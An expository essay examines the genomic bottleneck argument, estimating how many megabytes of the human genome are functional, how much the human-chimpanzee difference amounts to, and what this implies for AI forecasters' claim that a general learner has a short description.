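# The genomic bottleneck and the description length of the brain's learning algorithm

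## The argument from a small genome

The genomic bottleneck is the gap between how much information a genome can carry and how much more it would take to list every connection in a large brain. The human genome holds under a gigabyte of raw data, and a list of the connections in one human brain would take several hundred thousand times as much. Neuroscientists treat this gap as a clue to how brains get their wiring. Some AI forecasters go further and argue that if such a small genome is enough to grow a brain that learns language, mathematics and everything else people learn, then the design for such a learner must be compact, and engineers might one day write it down. They care about the design's description length, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it on a given machine.

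### Base pairs, synapses and learning rules

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. DNA has two strands, each a chain built from four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. A always pairs with T, and C with G, so one strand determines the other. Each base pair (a letter with its partner) is therefore one of four options and holds at most two bits (log₂ 4 = 2). The average is lower if some letters are more common than others or if one stretch repeats another, and a letter that can change without affecting the organism holds no information the organism uses. One copy of the human genome has about three billion base pairs, so it holds at most about six billion bits.

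Genes, in the narrow sense, are stretches of DNA that code for proteins. Changeux, Goulas and Hilgetag (2020), in *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, count no more than 20,000 to 25,000 of them in humans, and these coding sequences take up only 1.2% of the genome. Part of the rest is regulatory DNA, where proteins bind to turn genes on or off, or to raise or lower their activity. Nearly every cell in a body has the same genome, and differences in regulation make one cell a neuron and another a liver cell.

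Neurons signal to one another across junctions called synapses, each of which has a strength. The human brain has at least 87 billion neurons, by the count Changeux, Goulas and Hilgetag use, compared with 6.4 billion in a macaque. Estimates of the number of synapses vary more. Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, uses 10¹⁴. *The Human Connectome* (2005), an early proposal for mapping the brain's connections, gives 10¹⁵. A connectome is a map of all neurons and the connections between them.

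A learning algorithm must also be distinguished from what it has learned. An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units, with adjustable numbers called weights in place of synaptic strengths. If every unit connects to every other, as in an example of Zador's, a network of N units has about N² weights, so a thousand units need about a million weights and ten thousand need about a hundred million. The same short text describes the training procedure for both networks: compare the output with the right answer, nudge each weight in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeat. Copying a trained network requires all its weights, while training a new one requires the procedure, the layout of the network and the data. Turing (1950) had already separated the fixed rules by which a learning machine operates from the rules that learning changes, which he described as "claiming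 only an ephemeral validity".

In a brain, a learning rule says how connections change with activity or reward. A wiring rule says which kinds of neurons connect, without listing individual connections. Zador's limiting case of a wiring rule is a grid in which each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. One sentence can describe such a grid for any number of neurons, though the resulting network probably wouldn't be very interesting. The roundworm *C. elegans* provides a more lifelike case. *Using Expression Profiles of Caenorhabditis elegans Neurons To Identify Genes* reports that combinations of a few genes, active in neighbouring neurons, predict with good accuracy whether the neurons form a synapse. The method favoured small combinations from the start, which biases the finding somewhat. But an older observation supports it. A worm neuron that ends up among unusual neighbours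 makes a different set of synapses, which would be odd if each synapse had its own separate genes.

### The steps

Laid out in order, the argument runs:

1. The human genome is small, at most about six billion bits.
2. The brain's wiring is large. A list of it would take far more bits than that.
3. So the genome does not list the wiring.
4. So the genome holds rules, and the wiring comes out of those rules as the brain grows and learns.
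5. So the innate design for general intelligence (the ability to learn and reason across the whole range of things people do) is short, since it fits into a genome that also has to build the rest of the body.
6. So a short program for general intelligence exists, and people may find it.

The first three steps are arithmetic. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so listing 10¹⁴ connections takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. This is Zador's estimate, and it leaves out the strengths of the synapses. If each neuron connected only to partners among its nearest hundred thousand, each connection would take 17 bits and the list would be about half as long, but still far too long for the genome. *Lost in translation*, a commentary on the same gap, allows only one bit per synapse, and its total of 10¹⁴ bits is still more than ten thousand times what the genome can hold.

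This arithmetic shows only that a genome cannot specify most possible wirings in full. A string of *n* bits can single out at most 2ⁿ different things, and there are far more possible wirings than that. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Koulakov, Shuvaev and colleagues, 2022) accordingly refers to the information that an *arbitrary* circuit would need. A real brain's wiring may be so regular that a short description generates it, as with the grid, or the genome may leave most of the detail to experience and chance. The arithmetic doesn't determine how much each contributes.

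Papers have drawn different conclusions from the genome's small size. *Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size"* (2016) infers that the brain must be regular, because no object can be more complex than the program and data that produce it. On this argument, the brain's true complexity must lie many orders of magnitude below that of an exhaustive wiring list. This holds for what the genome alone contributes, but not for an adult brain, whose inputs also include decades of sensory data and a great deal of molecular noise. *Lost in translation* infers instead that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in all individuals. Comparing the wiring of several members of one species would help to settle this, and one early comparison favours the second view. Changeux (2012), in *Synaptic Epigenesis and the Evolution of Higher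 Brain Functions*, describes an electron-microscope study of *Poecilia formosa*, a fish that reproduces by cloning. The branching of identified motor neurons differed between genetically identical fish, and even between the left and right sides of one fish, yet they all swam the same way.

Steps 5 and 6 depend on other kinds of evidence. The length of the design depends partly on the functional fraction, the share of the genome whose sequence matters to the organism, and partly on how much of that share serves the brain. Atlases of cell types and gene activity help estimate the brain's portion. The length also depends on the interpreter, which reads a program and carries it out. For a genome, the interpreter is the egg cell, its chemistry and the developing body, and a short program may rely heavily on a complex interpreter.

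The clause "and people may find it" does not follow from the program's existence. There are 2ⁿ possible programs of *n* bits, and a program that takes up a thousandth of the genome's capacity still has six million bits. Evolution searched for hundreds of millions of years and, by Zador's estimate, tested quadrillions of individuals. Turing thought an experimenter could go faster, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a remedy instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. The relevant evidence from computing is how much code working learning systems need and whether a small network can generate a large, capable one.

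### Where the argument comes from

Turing reached something like step 5 before anyone knew the structure of DNA. He guessed that a machine would need no more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to do well at the imitation game, his test in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people at his pace would have needed about fifty years to write that much. Turing preferred to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and equated the structure of the child machine with hereditary material. He hoped the mechanism would be small, but had no measurement of heredity to support this. He also left open whether to keep the child machine as simple as possible or to build in a complete system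 of logical inference. A few months later, in a letter to the anatomist J. Z. Young, Turing (1951) connected his new mathematical theory of embryology to the structure of the brain. According to the archive's summary, the "genetical embryological mechanism" has to achieve that structure.

The next generation raised the puzzle of how so few genes could specify so many synapses. *A Theory of the Epigenesis of Neuronal Networks by Selective Stabilization of Synapses* (Changeux, Courrège and Danchin, 1973) proposed a formal model in which a growing network makes unstable connections, and activity then stabilizes some while others degenerate. Changeux and Danchin's 1976 review in *Nature* became the more quoted statement of the theory, according to Academia Europaea's *Jean-Pierre Changeux*. Muscle provides a simple example. Three to five nerve endings reach each muscle fibre at birth, and activity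 governs the loss of all but one by adulthood. The genome therefore doesn't have to specify which ending survives. Changeux later wrote that the theory was meant to explain, among other things, how the brain became so much more complex while the number of genes stayed nearly constant. He gives a different motive in his memoir, which BrainFacts hosts. He recalls finding the biologist Jacques Monod too inclined to treat the nervous system as innate, and disagreeing with the view that experience merely validates existing connections.

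The name "genomic bottleneck" dates from Zador's 2019 article. He used it to describe how the innate processes that evolution has captured are compressed into the genome. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) framed the problem in terms of artificial networks, asking how a circuit with trillions of connections can arise from a comparatively simple genome.

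### The chimpanzee version

Another form of the argument compares the human and chimpanzee genomes and doesn't use the synapse count. Unlike chimpanzees, humans write, prove theorems and build aircraft. Yet the two lineages split only some millions of years ago, and their genomes differ little, so whatever turned an ape's brain into a human one must have a short description. Forecasters who use this version usually add that the change must have improved something general, because it was too small to contain separate designs for law, chess and physics, none of which shaped human evolution.

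Brain size shows how a tiny genetic change could have a large effect. Neurons descend from progenitor cells, and each extra round in which every progenitor splits into two progenitors doubles the pool. The human brain has about fourteen times as many neurons as the macaque's, and fewer than four doublings would cover that ratio if nothing else changed. Changeux, Goulas and Hilgetag propose that a small set of regulatory events of this sort leads to more neurons and more cortical areas, and that a long childhood then exposes the growing network to people and culture. They point to several genes that affect the growth of the cortex and have extra copies only in humans. They call their account a working hypothesis and say much of it is speculative, partly because knowledge of human wiring comes largely from indirect imaging and from other mammals.

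Even if they are right, the comparison measures only the length of the changes that turn an ape brain into a human brain, not the length of the ape brain's own description. A program that starts from a chimpanzee's brain may be very short, but no engineer has a chimpanzee's brain in software. Comparative genomics also cannot distinguish changes that improved a general learner from changes that enlarged a brain full of specialized circuits.

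### Two readings of one mismatch

Zador accepts much of this. He finds no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's doesn't, and he thinks human intelligence may be only a small step beyond a mouse's. But he thinks reaching mouse-level intelligence is the hard part. In his view, the genome encodes compressed wiring rules, and most of what animals do comes from the circuits those rules build, with learning adding to them. AI forecasters who favour a compact general learner instead infer from the genome's small size that it has little room for knowledge and must mostly encode a method for acquiring it, as the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2011.

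They disagree at step 4, over the word "rules". Wiring rules and learning rules are both short compared with a list of synapses, so the size of the gap is not evidence for one over the other. Six billion bits is also not obviously too little for a good deal of built-in knowledge. By Turing's figures, it is three times the content of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and six times what he thought a machine needed to pass as an adult. But six billion bits is a ceiling. Only part of the genome is functional, and some of that part serves the rest of the body, so the room for knowledge is certainly smaller, and the forecasters' inference depends a good deal on how much smaller.

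Both sides have to accept that a learner needs some built-in assumptions. The no-free-lunch theorem for learning, which Zador cites, states that every learning method does badly on some distribution of data. Any method that works in this world therefore owes part of its success to assumptions that suit this world. A compact general learner would rely on a few broad assumptions, such as that nearby points in an image tend to belong together, whereas Zador expects many specific ones. The evidence that can distinguish these views is mostly about what an animal can do before it has had a chance to learn, and which circuits still form when an experimenter withholds the experience that normally shapes them.

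## How much information the human genome holds

The genome can carry at most six billion bits. A more realistic figure excludes DNA whose sequence makes no difference to the organism. Estimates of how much DNA that is vary widely, mostly because researchers define "function" differently.

### From base pairs to megabytes

One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. At two bits each, that comes to 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Most cells carry two copies, one from each parent, and studies of mutation often count both. The second copy adds very little information, because it matches the first at nearly every position and a short list of differences would reproduce it.

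Half to two-thirds of the human genome's 775 megabytes consists of inactivated transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that once copied themselves from place to place and no longer can (Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens, 2020, *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*). Genome size is also a poor guide to an organism's complexity. Lungfish have sixty times as much DNA as humans, and the genomes of flowering plants vary about a thousandfold in size. If every base pair mattered, a lungfish would need a far longer description than a person, which is hard to believe.

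### How much of the sequence matters

Geneticists mostly estimate the functional fraction of the genome by comparing species. A mutation that breaks something useful tends to disappear because its carriers leave fewer descendants, while a mutation in useless DNA can persist. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, describes the result as a survivorship bias, in which the bases that matter stay the same over tens of millions of years and the others drift. Geneticists call a sequence constrained if it has changed less than drift would predict.

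Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, aligned the genomes of two species and measured the distances between neighboring insertions and deletions, the mutations that add or remove letters. In DNA that selection doesn't protect, these mutations fall more or less at random, so very long gaps between them are rare. Real genomes have far more long gaps than random mutation would produce, presumably because selection removed the mutations that landed there. Adding up the surplus gives the amount of constrained sequence that the two species share.

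The result depends on which species Rands and colleagues compare. Humans and mice share about 69 million constrained base pairs, and humans and horses about 111 million. They attribute this to turnover, in which stretches of DNA gain and lose functions over time, so distant relatives have fewer functional stretches in common. By their estimate, half of the constrained sequence outside protein-coding genes turns over in about 127 million years, whereas half of the coding sequence would take more than a billion. Extrapolating to zero distance gives 253 million constrained base pairs for humans today, or 8.2% of the genome, with a 95% interval of 7.1% to 9.2%. This is more than twice what they measured in any pair that includes humans, so the estimate depends heavily on the extrapolation. They assume, for instance, that all elements of one class turn over at the same rate, and the interval doesn't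 include the error this may cause.

Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023) made a newer estimate without such extrapolation in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*. They scored each human base by how little it had changed across the 240 species in the Zoonomia genome alignment. They then compared these scores with those of ancient transposable elements, which they took as a sample of DNA not protected by selection, and found that at least 332 million bases, or 10.7% of the genome, are constrained. If some of those elements do have a function, the true figure is higher.

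This comparison estimates how many bases are constrained but does not identify all of them. When Christmas and colleagues tested bases one at a time and allowed 5% of the hits to be false, 101 million bases qualified, or 3.26% of the genome. Allowing 20% false hits raised the share to 7.56%. A companion paper, *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, gives the project's genome-wide figure as about 13% instead of 10.7%. An older scan of 34 mammals, *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome*, found 215 million constrained bases, or about 7%.

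Comparisons across all mammals can miss sequence that became useful only recently. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* provides evidence of such sequence in regulatory elements that are constrained only among primates. In data from 141,456 people, the genes these elements probably control had fewer disabling mutations than expected, so selection seems to protect the elements in humans too.

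On the other hand, a constrained base may hold less than two bits. Genes specify proteins in three-base sequences called codons. The 64 possible codons have only 21 outcomes (20 amino acids and a stop signal), so each codon holds at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits, instead of six. This redundancy shows in the Zoonomia scores, where 74.1% of the positions at which any change alters the amino acid pass the strict test, compared with 18.5% of those at which no change does.

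In 2012, ENCODE, a project that mapped biochemical activity across the genome, reached a very different estimate, classifying 80% of the genome as functional. It recorded where cells copy DNA into RNA, where regulatory proteins bind and how cells package the DNA, and it counted any region with at least one of these signs as functional. Rands and colleagues object that the estimate then depends on which experiments someone runs and where they set the statistical cutoffs. They also question whether a stretch of DNA is functional merely because a cell transcribes it.

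The dispute is partly about what "function" means. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but natural selection kept them for the pumping. ENCODE counted everything DNA does, whereas the constraint studies count only what selection maintains. The second approach is the better measure of information because only it leaves out letters that make no difference. In ENCODE's own data, 9% of the genome falls into the narrower categories most likely to contain selected sequence: coding exons, the short motifs where proteins bind, and the footprints those proteins leave.

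### A limit from harmful mutations

*An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (Graur, 2017) derives its limit without comparing species, using the fact that a genome with more functional positions is exposed to more harmful mutations. Let *n* be the number of functional positions and *μ* the chance of a harmful mutation at each one per generation. If the effects multiply, the average person's fitness is (1 − 2*μ*)ⁿ of what it would be with no harmful mutations. To keep the population constant, people must have an average of 1/(1 − 2*μ*)ⁿ children each, which is close to e^(2*μn*).

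For most of human history the replacement number has stayed between about 1.05 and 1.75 children per person, and Graur takes 2 as the most a population could sustain. With his lowest value for *μ*, 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, a functional fraction of 15% requires 2.1. A fraction of 80% requires 51, so each couple would need 102 children, of whom all but two would die or fail to reproduce. Graur therefore sets the limit at 15%. The PubMed abstract for *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* gives 25% instead, as does the University of Houston's *New Limits to Functional Portion of Human Genome Reported*, which adds that the true share is probably between 10% and 15%.

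This ceiling is much less certain than it looks. Graur's lowest *μ* assumes that only 4% of mutations in functional DNA are harmful, although he reads the experimental evidence as pointing to about 40%. At the same overall mutation rate, 40% would lower the ceiling to about 1.4%, barely more than the coding sequence alone. He concludes that the harmful share must be small, but the formula itself may be wrong. *Mutation load under additive fitness effects* uses an estimate of 2.2 harmful mutations per person per generation. At that rate, the standard formula predicts that 89% of offspring die without reproducing and that each woman needs about 18 children to maintain the population, yet human populations persist with far fewer.

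Galeota-Sprung and colleagues think it is a mistake to compare everyone with a person who has no harmful mutations. If 5% of the genome is functional and the other values are typical, the chance that a given person has none is about e⁻³²⁰, so no such person has ever lived. They instead compare the average person with the fittest person likely to exist in a population of a billion, whose relative fitness is about e^(5√(*nus*)). Here *n* is again the number of functional positions, *u* is the harmful mutation rate at each, and *s* is the fraction of fitness lost to a mutation that is present in both copies. With 5% of the genome functional and *s* at 1%, the fittest person has 1.56 times the average fitness, whereas a person with no harmful mutations would have 4.95 times. Even if the whole genome were functional, the fittest person would have only 7.4 times the average fitness, or 1.9 times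 if *s* is 0.1%.

They also argue that Graur counted each position twice, and that correcting this alone would double his upper limit on the functional fraction. They take no position on the true fraction and consider many criticisms of ENCODE well founded. But if they are right, mutation load is weak evidence against a large fraction, and the case for a small one has to rest on other data.

*The Case for Junk DNA* makes one such argument that doesn't depend on how many children people can have. It cites estimates of 70 to 150 new mutations per generation, of which 2.1 to 10 are harmful, and infers that at most about 10% of the genome has a detectable function. That limit would be too low if many mutations in functional DNA are harmless, but it agrees fairly well with the comparisons between species.

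### A range, and the brain's share of it

At two bits per base, the estimates convert as follows:

| Estimate | What it counts | Share of genome | Megabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas and colleagues, strict test | Individual bases constrained across mammals | 3.26% | 25 |
| *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome* | Constrained stretches in 34 mammals | 7% | 54 |
| Rands and colleagues | Sequence now protected from insertions and deletions | 8.2% | 63 |
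| Christmas and colleagues, genome-wide | Minimum number of constrained bases | 10.7% | 83 |
| Graur | Ceiling from mutation load | 15% | 116 |
| ENCODE | Any biochemical activity | 80% | 620 |

A defensible range for the functional sequence is about 25 to 120 megabytes, and most direct estimates fall between 50 and 85. The low end counts only bases that pass the strict test, while the high end also allows for recent or weakly protected sequence. Even 120 megabytes is slightly less than the billion bits Turing estimated for the imitation game, but it could still hold a good deal of built-in knowledge if all of it were used to specify the brain.

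The brain shares the genome's information with the rest of the body, and nobody can separate out a portion for the brain alone. Most genes are active in the brain, and most of those are also active in other organs. A neuron needs the same basic machinery as a liver cell to make proteins and extract energy from food. Genes that guide development are shared too. The most conserved genes in the Zoonomia data include an unusually large number that process RNA, which all cells need to do, and many that organize the embryo. The embryo-organizing genes include the HOX genes, which help lay out both the spinal cord and the limbs.

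How much of the genome specifies the brain therefore depends on what is counted. Counting all the DNA a brain needs would include nearly the whole functional genome, while counting only what no other organ uses would give a much smaller number but omit many of the genes that build the brain. An engineer designing a learner wants something in between, because the design does not need instructions for digesting sugar but may well need whatever a shared gene contributes to the brain's wiring. The range of 25 to 120 megabytes is best treated as an upper bound on the brain's innate specification, though it leaves out the egg cell that reads the sequence.

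### The gap between genome and cortex

Koulakov and colleagues (2024) compare the information in the genome with that needed to specify the connections in the human cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. They assume 10¹⁰ cortical neurons, at least 10¹⁵ bits for the connections and about 10⁹ bits for the genome, a difference of five to six orders of magnitude. They estimate that a list of only the existing connections would take about 260 terabytes. Koulakov's lecture slides, *Brain evolution as a machine learning algorithm*, give about 400 terabytes, assuming 10⁴ synapses per neuron and 33 bits to identify the partner neuron at each synapse.

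The ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table compares the size of the wiring, recorded in several ways, with the size of the raw genome and with the 63 megabytes implied by Rands and colleagues' estimate.

| Way of recording the wiring | Terabytes | Times the raw genome | Times the functional genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit for each of 10¹⁴ synapses | 12.5 | 16,000 | 200,000 |
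| List of cortical connections, 2024 paper | 260 | 340,000 | 4 million |
| List of cortical connections, lecture slides | 400 | 520,000 | 6 million |
| 10¹⁵ synapses in the whole brain, 37 bits each | 4,600 | 6 million | 73 million |
| One bit for every possible pair of 10¹⁰ neurons | 12.5 million | 16 billion | 200 billion |

The last row records whether each pair of neurons is connected. Nearly all its entries would be zeros, because a cortical neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. Recording the strength of each synapse would add fairly little to the lists that give every connection an address, since distinguishing sixteen strengths takes four bits and an address takes 33 in the lecture slides. The same four bits per synapse would make the first row's total five times as large, or about 60 terabytes.

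In every row, the wiring takes far more information than the genome holds, so we can safely conclude that the genome can't list the brain's connections. The exact ratio means less, because it depends heavily on the format of the list. The totals also include detail that may not matter. Two brains with different connections can support the same behaviour, as the cloned fish illustrate. Nobody knows how much information it would take to specify *some* wiring that works as well as a human's, but it could be far less than 260 terabytes. A small enough animal has no such gap. The roundworm's genome, for example, has room to list its wiring many times over.

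### Whether size is the real constraint

The word "bottleneck" suggests that brains would receive more innate information if the genome had room for it. People who apply the idea to AI disagree about this. If about nine-tenths of the genome is junk, storage doesn't look scarce. Hundreds of megabytes of spare DNA were available if animals generally benefited from passing on more information, and lungfish cells copy much more DNA than human cells do.

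But that only addresses the burden of copying DNA. Functional DNA must also survive mutation, so selection has to keep removing damaged versions. Junk doesn't need this maintenance, so its abundance isn't evidence that functional DNA is easy to maintain. If a gene takes up many bases but brings only a small benefit, mutations could damage it faster than selection can preserve it.

This mutational burden may be constant per base, though, in which case it doesn't limit how many functional bases a genome can hold. At the harmful mutation rate that Galeota-Sprung and colleagues use, 5 × 10⁻⁹ per base, a gene with a thousand functional bases suffers a harmful mutation in about one copy in 200,000 each generation. If the gene's benefit outweighs that loss, selection can keep it. This holds whether the animal has a hundred such genes or a hundred thousand, provided that the genes work mostly independently.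 A gene can then be too long for selection to maintain, given its benefit, but there's no obvious limit on how many genes an animal can have.

The counterargument is that all genes draw on the same limited supply of selection. Suppose each parent has *k* offspring on average, with each child credited half to its mother and half to its father, and one of the *k* survives to reproduce. Picking that one supplies log₂ *k* bits per generation, or two bits if *k* is four. If mutations across the whole genome erase more than that, function decays somewhere. A new gene can then survive only if the mutation rate falls or an existing function comes to need fewer bases. (How quickly selection can add new information is a related but separate limit.)

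This is close to the mutation-load argument and has a similar weakness. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, so one individual's failure to reproduce can remove many harmful mutations at once. In the model of Galeota-Sprung and colleagues, doubling the functional fraction of the genome from 5% to 10% raises the relative fitness of the fittest person only from 1.56 to 1.88. Maintenance probably does impose some burden, but there is no good evidence that humans have reached a hard limit.

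The functional part of the genome could also stay small even if genome size were unlimited. Suppose a genome has *N* bases and a particular brain design depends on only *M* of them. The other *N* − *M* can take any values, so 4^(*N* − *M*) different genomes produce that design. If a design depends on one fewer base, four times as many genomes produce it, and mutations can break it in one fewer place. A blind search is therefore more likely to find short designs and to keep them. Koulakov and colleagues suggest that the genome's limited size forces evolution to extract the most useful wiring patterns, which would make this physical limit an advantage. If the informal argument above is right, some of that pressure would exist even without the limit.

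The genome may be limited less by its storage capacity than by how it affects the mind, which it can do only indirectly, by directing how the brain grows. Perhaps it can make a child more interested in people but cannot install a method for adding numbers, even with bases to spare. Specific innate behaviours count against a strong version of this view, and Koulakov and colleagues cite web-building in spiders and fear of fox odour in rats. Dam-building in beavers is a less clear example, because captive beavers gnaw wood they have no use for, which suggests an innate taste for chewing more than a stored plan for a dam. A good test would be whether a few mutations could hardwire a skill like the hand movements for shaping a flint tool.

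On another reading, the important limit is that learning can't be written back into DNA. A person may study for decades, but none of that knowledge reaches the genome a child inherits. Koulakov and colleagues remove this limit in their simulations by using a network's trained weights to revise the simulated genome for the next generation, which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. Engineers can more simply copy the weights from one machine to another.

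If the real bottleneck is that what a brain learns can't be written back into the genome, then humans became good at learning because every generation had to start over, and the size of the genome had little to do with it. The upper bound on innate information would still hold, since it depends only on what the sequence contains. But it would no longer support the claim that a shortage of space in the genome forced evolution to find a compact general learner.

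## The human–chimpanzee difference in bytes

The limit of 25 to 120 megabytes covers everything innate about the human brain, including whatever humans share with other apes. Forecasters who argue from chimpanzees care only about what changed after the two lineages separated. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the separation to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. The size of the change since then can be estimated from the differences between the two genomes, or from the rate at which natural selection can add information.

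### Listing the differences

*Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* (Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium, 2005) aligned about 2.4 billion letters of the two genomes and found that 1.23% differed. That is about 35 million single-letter differences across the whole genome.

Suppose we list the letters to replace when turning the chimpanzee sequence into the human one. If the list runs in order along the genome, each entry can give the distance from the previous one. The average distance is 81 letters, and an efficient code needs about 7.8 bits per distance, compared with about 32 bits for a full address in a genome of three billion letters. The replacement is one of three other letters, which adds log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits. At 9.4 bits each, 35 million differences take about 330 million bits, or 41 megabytes.

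This leaves out insertions and deletions. The consortium counted about five million, affecting some 90 million letters, which is why *Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes* puts the difference at about 4% instead of 1%. A list of edits to the chimpanzee sequence needs only a position and a length for each deletion, but it must also include every letter of each insertion. Humans have 40 to 45 million letters that chimpanzees lack, which take about 11 megabytes at two bits each. The positions and lengths add roughly nine megabytes, since nearly all of these changes are shorter than 20 letters. The whole list is about 60 megabytes.

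Later alignments give somewhat higher figures. *MUMmer4*, which describes a genome alignment program, reports a difference of 1.93% over 2.78 billion letters. It attributes the increase to the extra sequence and to a method that may count more small insertions and deletions. Corrections of this size don't matter much here.

### What the complete ape genomes add

The 2005 draft had gaps, mostly where the DNA is repetitive and short fragments are hard to put in order. Yoo and colleagues sequenced six ape species, including the chimpanzee, almost completely from one end of each chromosome to the other. They found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome either fails to align with another ape's or doesn't match it one to one. This range covers comparisons among all the apes in the study, not just humans and chimpanzees. The regions that don't align or match one to one affect 5 to 15 times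 as many letters as single-letter differences do.

Spelling out that much sequence at two bits per letter would take about 97 to 210 megabytes, or roughly 1.6 to 3.5 times the 2005 total. But much of it lies in centromeres (the pinched regions where chromosomes attach to the machinery of cell division), in the caps near chromosome ends and in other long runs of repeats, which have short descriptions. In the gorilla genome, for example, one unit of about 36 letters fills 3.8 million letters of sequence. Writing those out takes nearly a megabyte, while "write this unit 105,000 times" takes about 72 bits for the unit and 17 for the number. The copies aren't identical, so a faithful description would be longer, but still far shorter than the sequence. The same repeat fills 842,000 letters in bonobos and only 56,000 in chimpanzees, although the two species are very closely related. Alignment programs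 also work poorly in repeats, so some of the gap is an artefact.

The repetitive regions do include some genes, and a few of these matter for the brain. Yoo and colleagues identified human-specific genes that earlier work had associated with the evolution of the frontal cortex, including *SRGAP2C* and *NOTCH2NL*. Both arose when a stretch of DNA was copied. It takes about 80 bits, or ten bytes, to specify where the original starts, how long it is and where the copy goes. Any later mutations in the copy add to this. A duplication can therefore add tens of thousands of letters to a genome but very little to its description length given the chimpanzee genome.

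### Which differences matter

Changes on the chimpanzee line don't help to explain the human brain, so a better list would include only the changes on the human line since the common ancestor. Mutations have accumulated at similar rates on both lines, so about half of the 35 million single-letter differences should have arisen on the human one. Listing 17.5 million changes takes about 23 megabytes. This is slightly more than half of the 41 megabytes for the full list, because the changes are farther apart and longer distances take more bits to record.

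If these changes fell evenly across the genome, the 8% to 11% that is functional would contain about two megabytes of them. But selection removes many mutations from functional DNA. The consortium estimated that 77% of changes to amino acids, the units of proteins, were harmful enough for selection to eliminate. Regulatory DNA is under weaker pressure, so selection has probably removed a smaller share of changes there. One to two megabytes is a reasonable range for the functional single-letter changes on the human line.

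As a rough check, Science News' *Chimps to People* puts the number of differences in protein-coding and other functional areas at up to three million. Listing half of them, 1.5 million, would take about two megabytes if positions were numbered only within those areas.

Even this figure includes many changes that make no difference. The typical protein differs between the species by two amino acids, one per lineage, and 29% of proteins are identical. According to the consortium, most of the protein changes that spread did so by chance and were neutral or slightly harmful. The comparison also used one copy of each genome, so 14% to 22% of the single-letter differences are variants that only some members of a species have.

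However, these counts may leave out sequence that became functional only in humans. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions in humans* (Luo, Mangan and colleagues, 2026) searched for such sequence in the stretches that changed fastest on the human line, whether or not other species conserve them. A 500-letter window needed at least 29 mutations to qualify. The study compared 20 complete ape and human genomes to exclude most differences that vary from person to person, but none of the human genomes came from African populations.

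They found 1,596 regions covering 1.7 million letters, or 0.05% of the genome. In cells of the developing brain and in heart muscle cells, some of these regions act as enhancers, which are pieces of regulatory DNA that raise a gene's activity. The regions show signs of ancient selection for beneficial changes, but they also have unusually high mutation rates, and many lie in repeats, so rapid change alone isn't good evidence that a region matters. Even if they all matter, spelling them out in full would add only about 425 kilobytes to the total.

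### How much selection could have added

The estimate so far counts changed letters regardless of why they changed. Another approach is to estimate how many bits natural selection could have put into the genome since the split. At about 25 years per generation, there have been 220,000 to 250,000 generations.

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined the information in a genetic change as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would occur by chance. Suppose one in 1,024 copies of a gene carries a useful variant. If selection spreads that variant to the whole population, it adds log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. If half of all offspring fail to reproduce, the carriers can at most double their share in each generation, so the spread takes at least ten generations and adds at most one bit in each.

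Yudkowsky made a similar calculation in a 2007 post, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. He put the usual amount of selection among mammals at roughly one bit per generation, which comes to about 31 kilobytes over 250,000 generations.

Kimura's own rate was lower, about 0.29 bits per generation, based on his estimate of the fitness a population loses while better variants replace worse ones. He concluded that animals had accumulated something like 10⁸ bits, or 12 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began. The limit in Worden's 1995 paper is lower still. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022), a postscript to that paper, restates it as "typically a small fraction of a bit per generation" for any one part of an organism. According to a critic's essay, *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, Worden inferred that humans can't have an innate device for acquiring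 language, because there had been no time for one to evolve since the split from chimpanzees. That inference depends on whether the limit is right.

The physicist David MacKay disputed it in 1999. He agreed that an organism that reproduces without sex gains at most about one bit per generation, but found that recombination, the reshuffling of the parents' genes in their offspring, raises the limit to the order of √*G*, where *G* is the size of the genome in bits. In a simple example, a genome has *G* sites, each with a better and a worse letter that are equally common, and fitness is the number of better letters. Individuals have *G*/2 better letters on average, with a standard deviation of √*G*/2. Breeding only from the fitter half of the population raises the average by about 0.4√*G* letters in one generation. Recombination then spreads the survivors' letters over new combinations, so the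 next generation again contains individuals far better and far worse than average. Without recombination, selection can only choose among the whole genomes that already exist.

For a functional genome of 500 million bits, √*G* is about 22,000. At that many bits per generation, selection could rewrite the whole functional genome in about 22,000 generations, less than a tenth of the time available. Real populations don't come close to this rate, because they lack the variation at every site that MacKay's model starts with. The genomes of two West African chimpanzees differ at only about 0.8 letters in a thousand, and human diversity is similar. The rate also falls as the better letters become common. But the model shows that a limit of one bit doesn't follow in general from how many offspring die.

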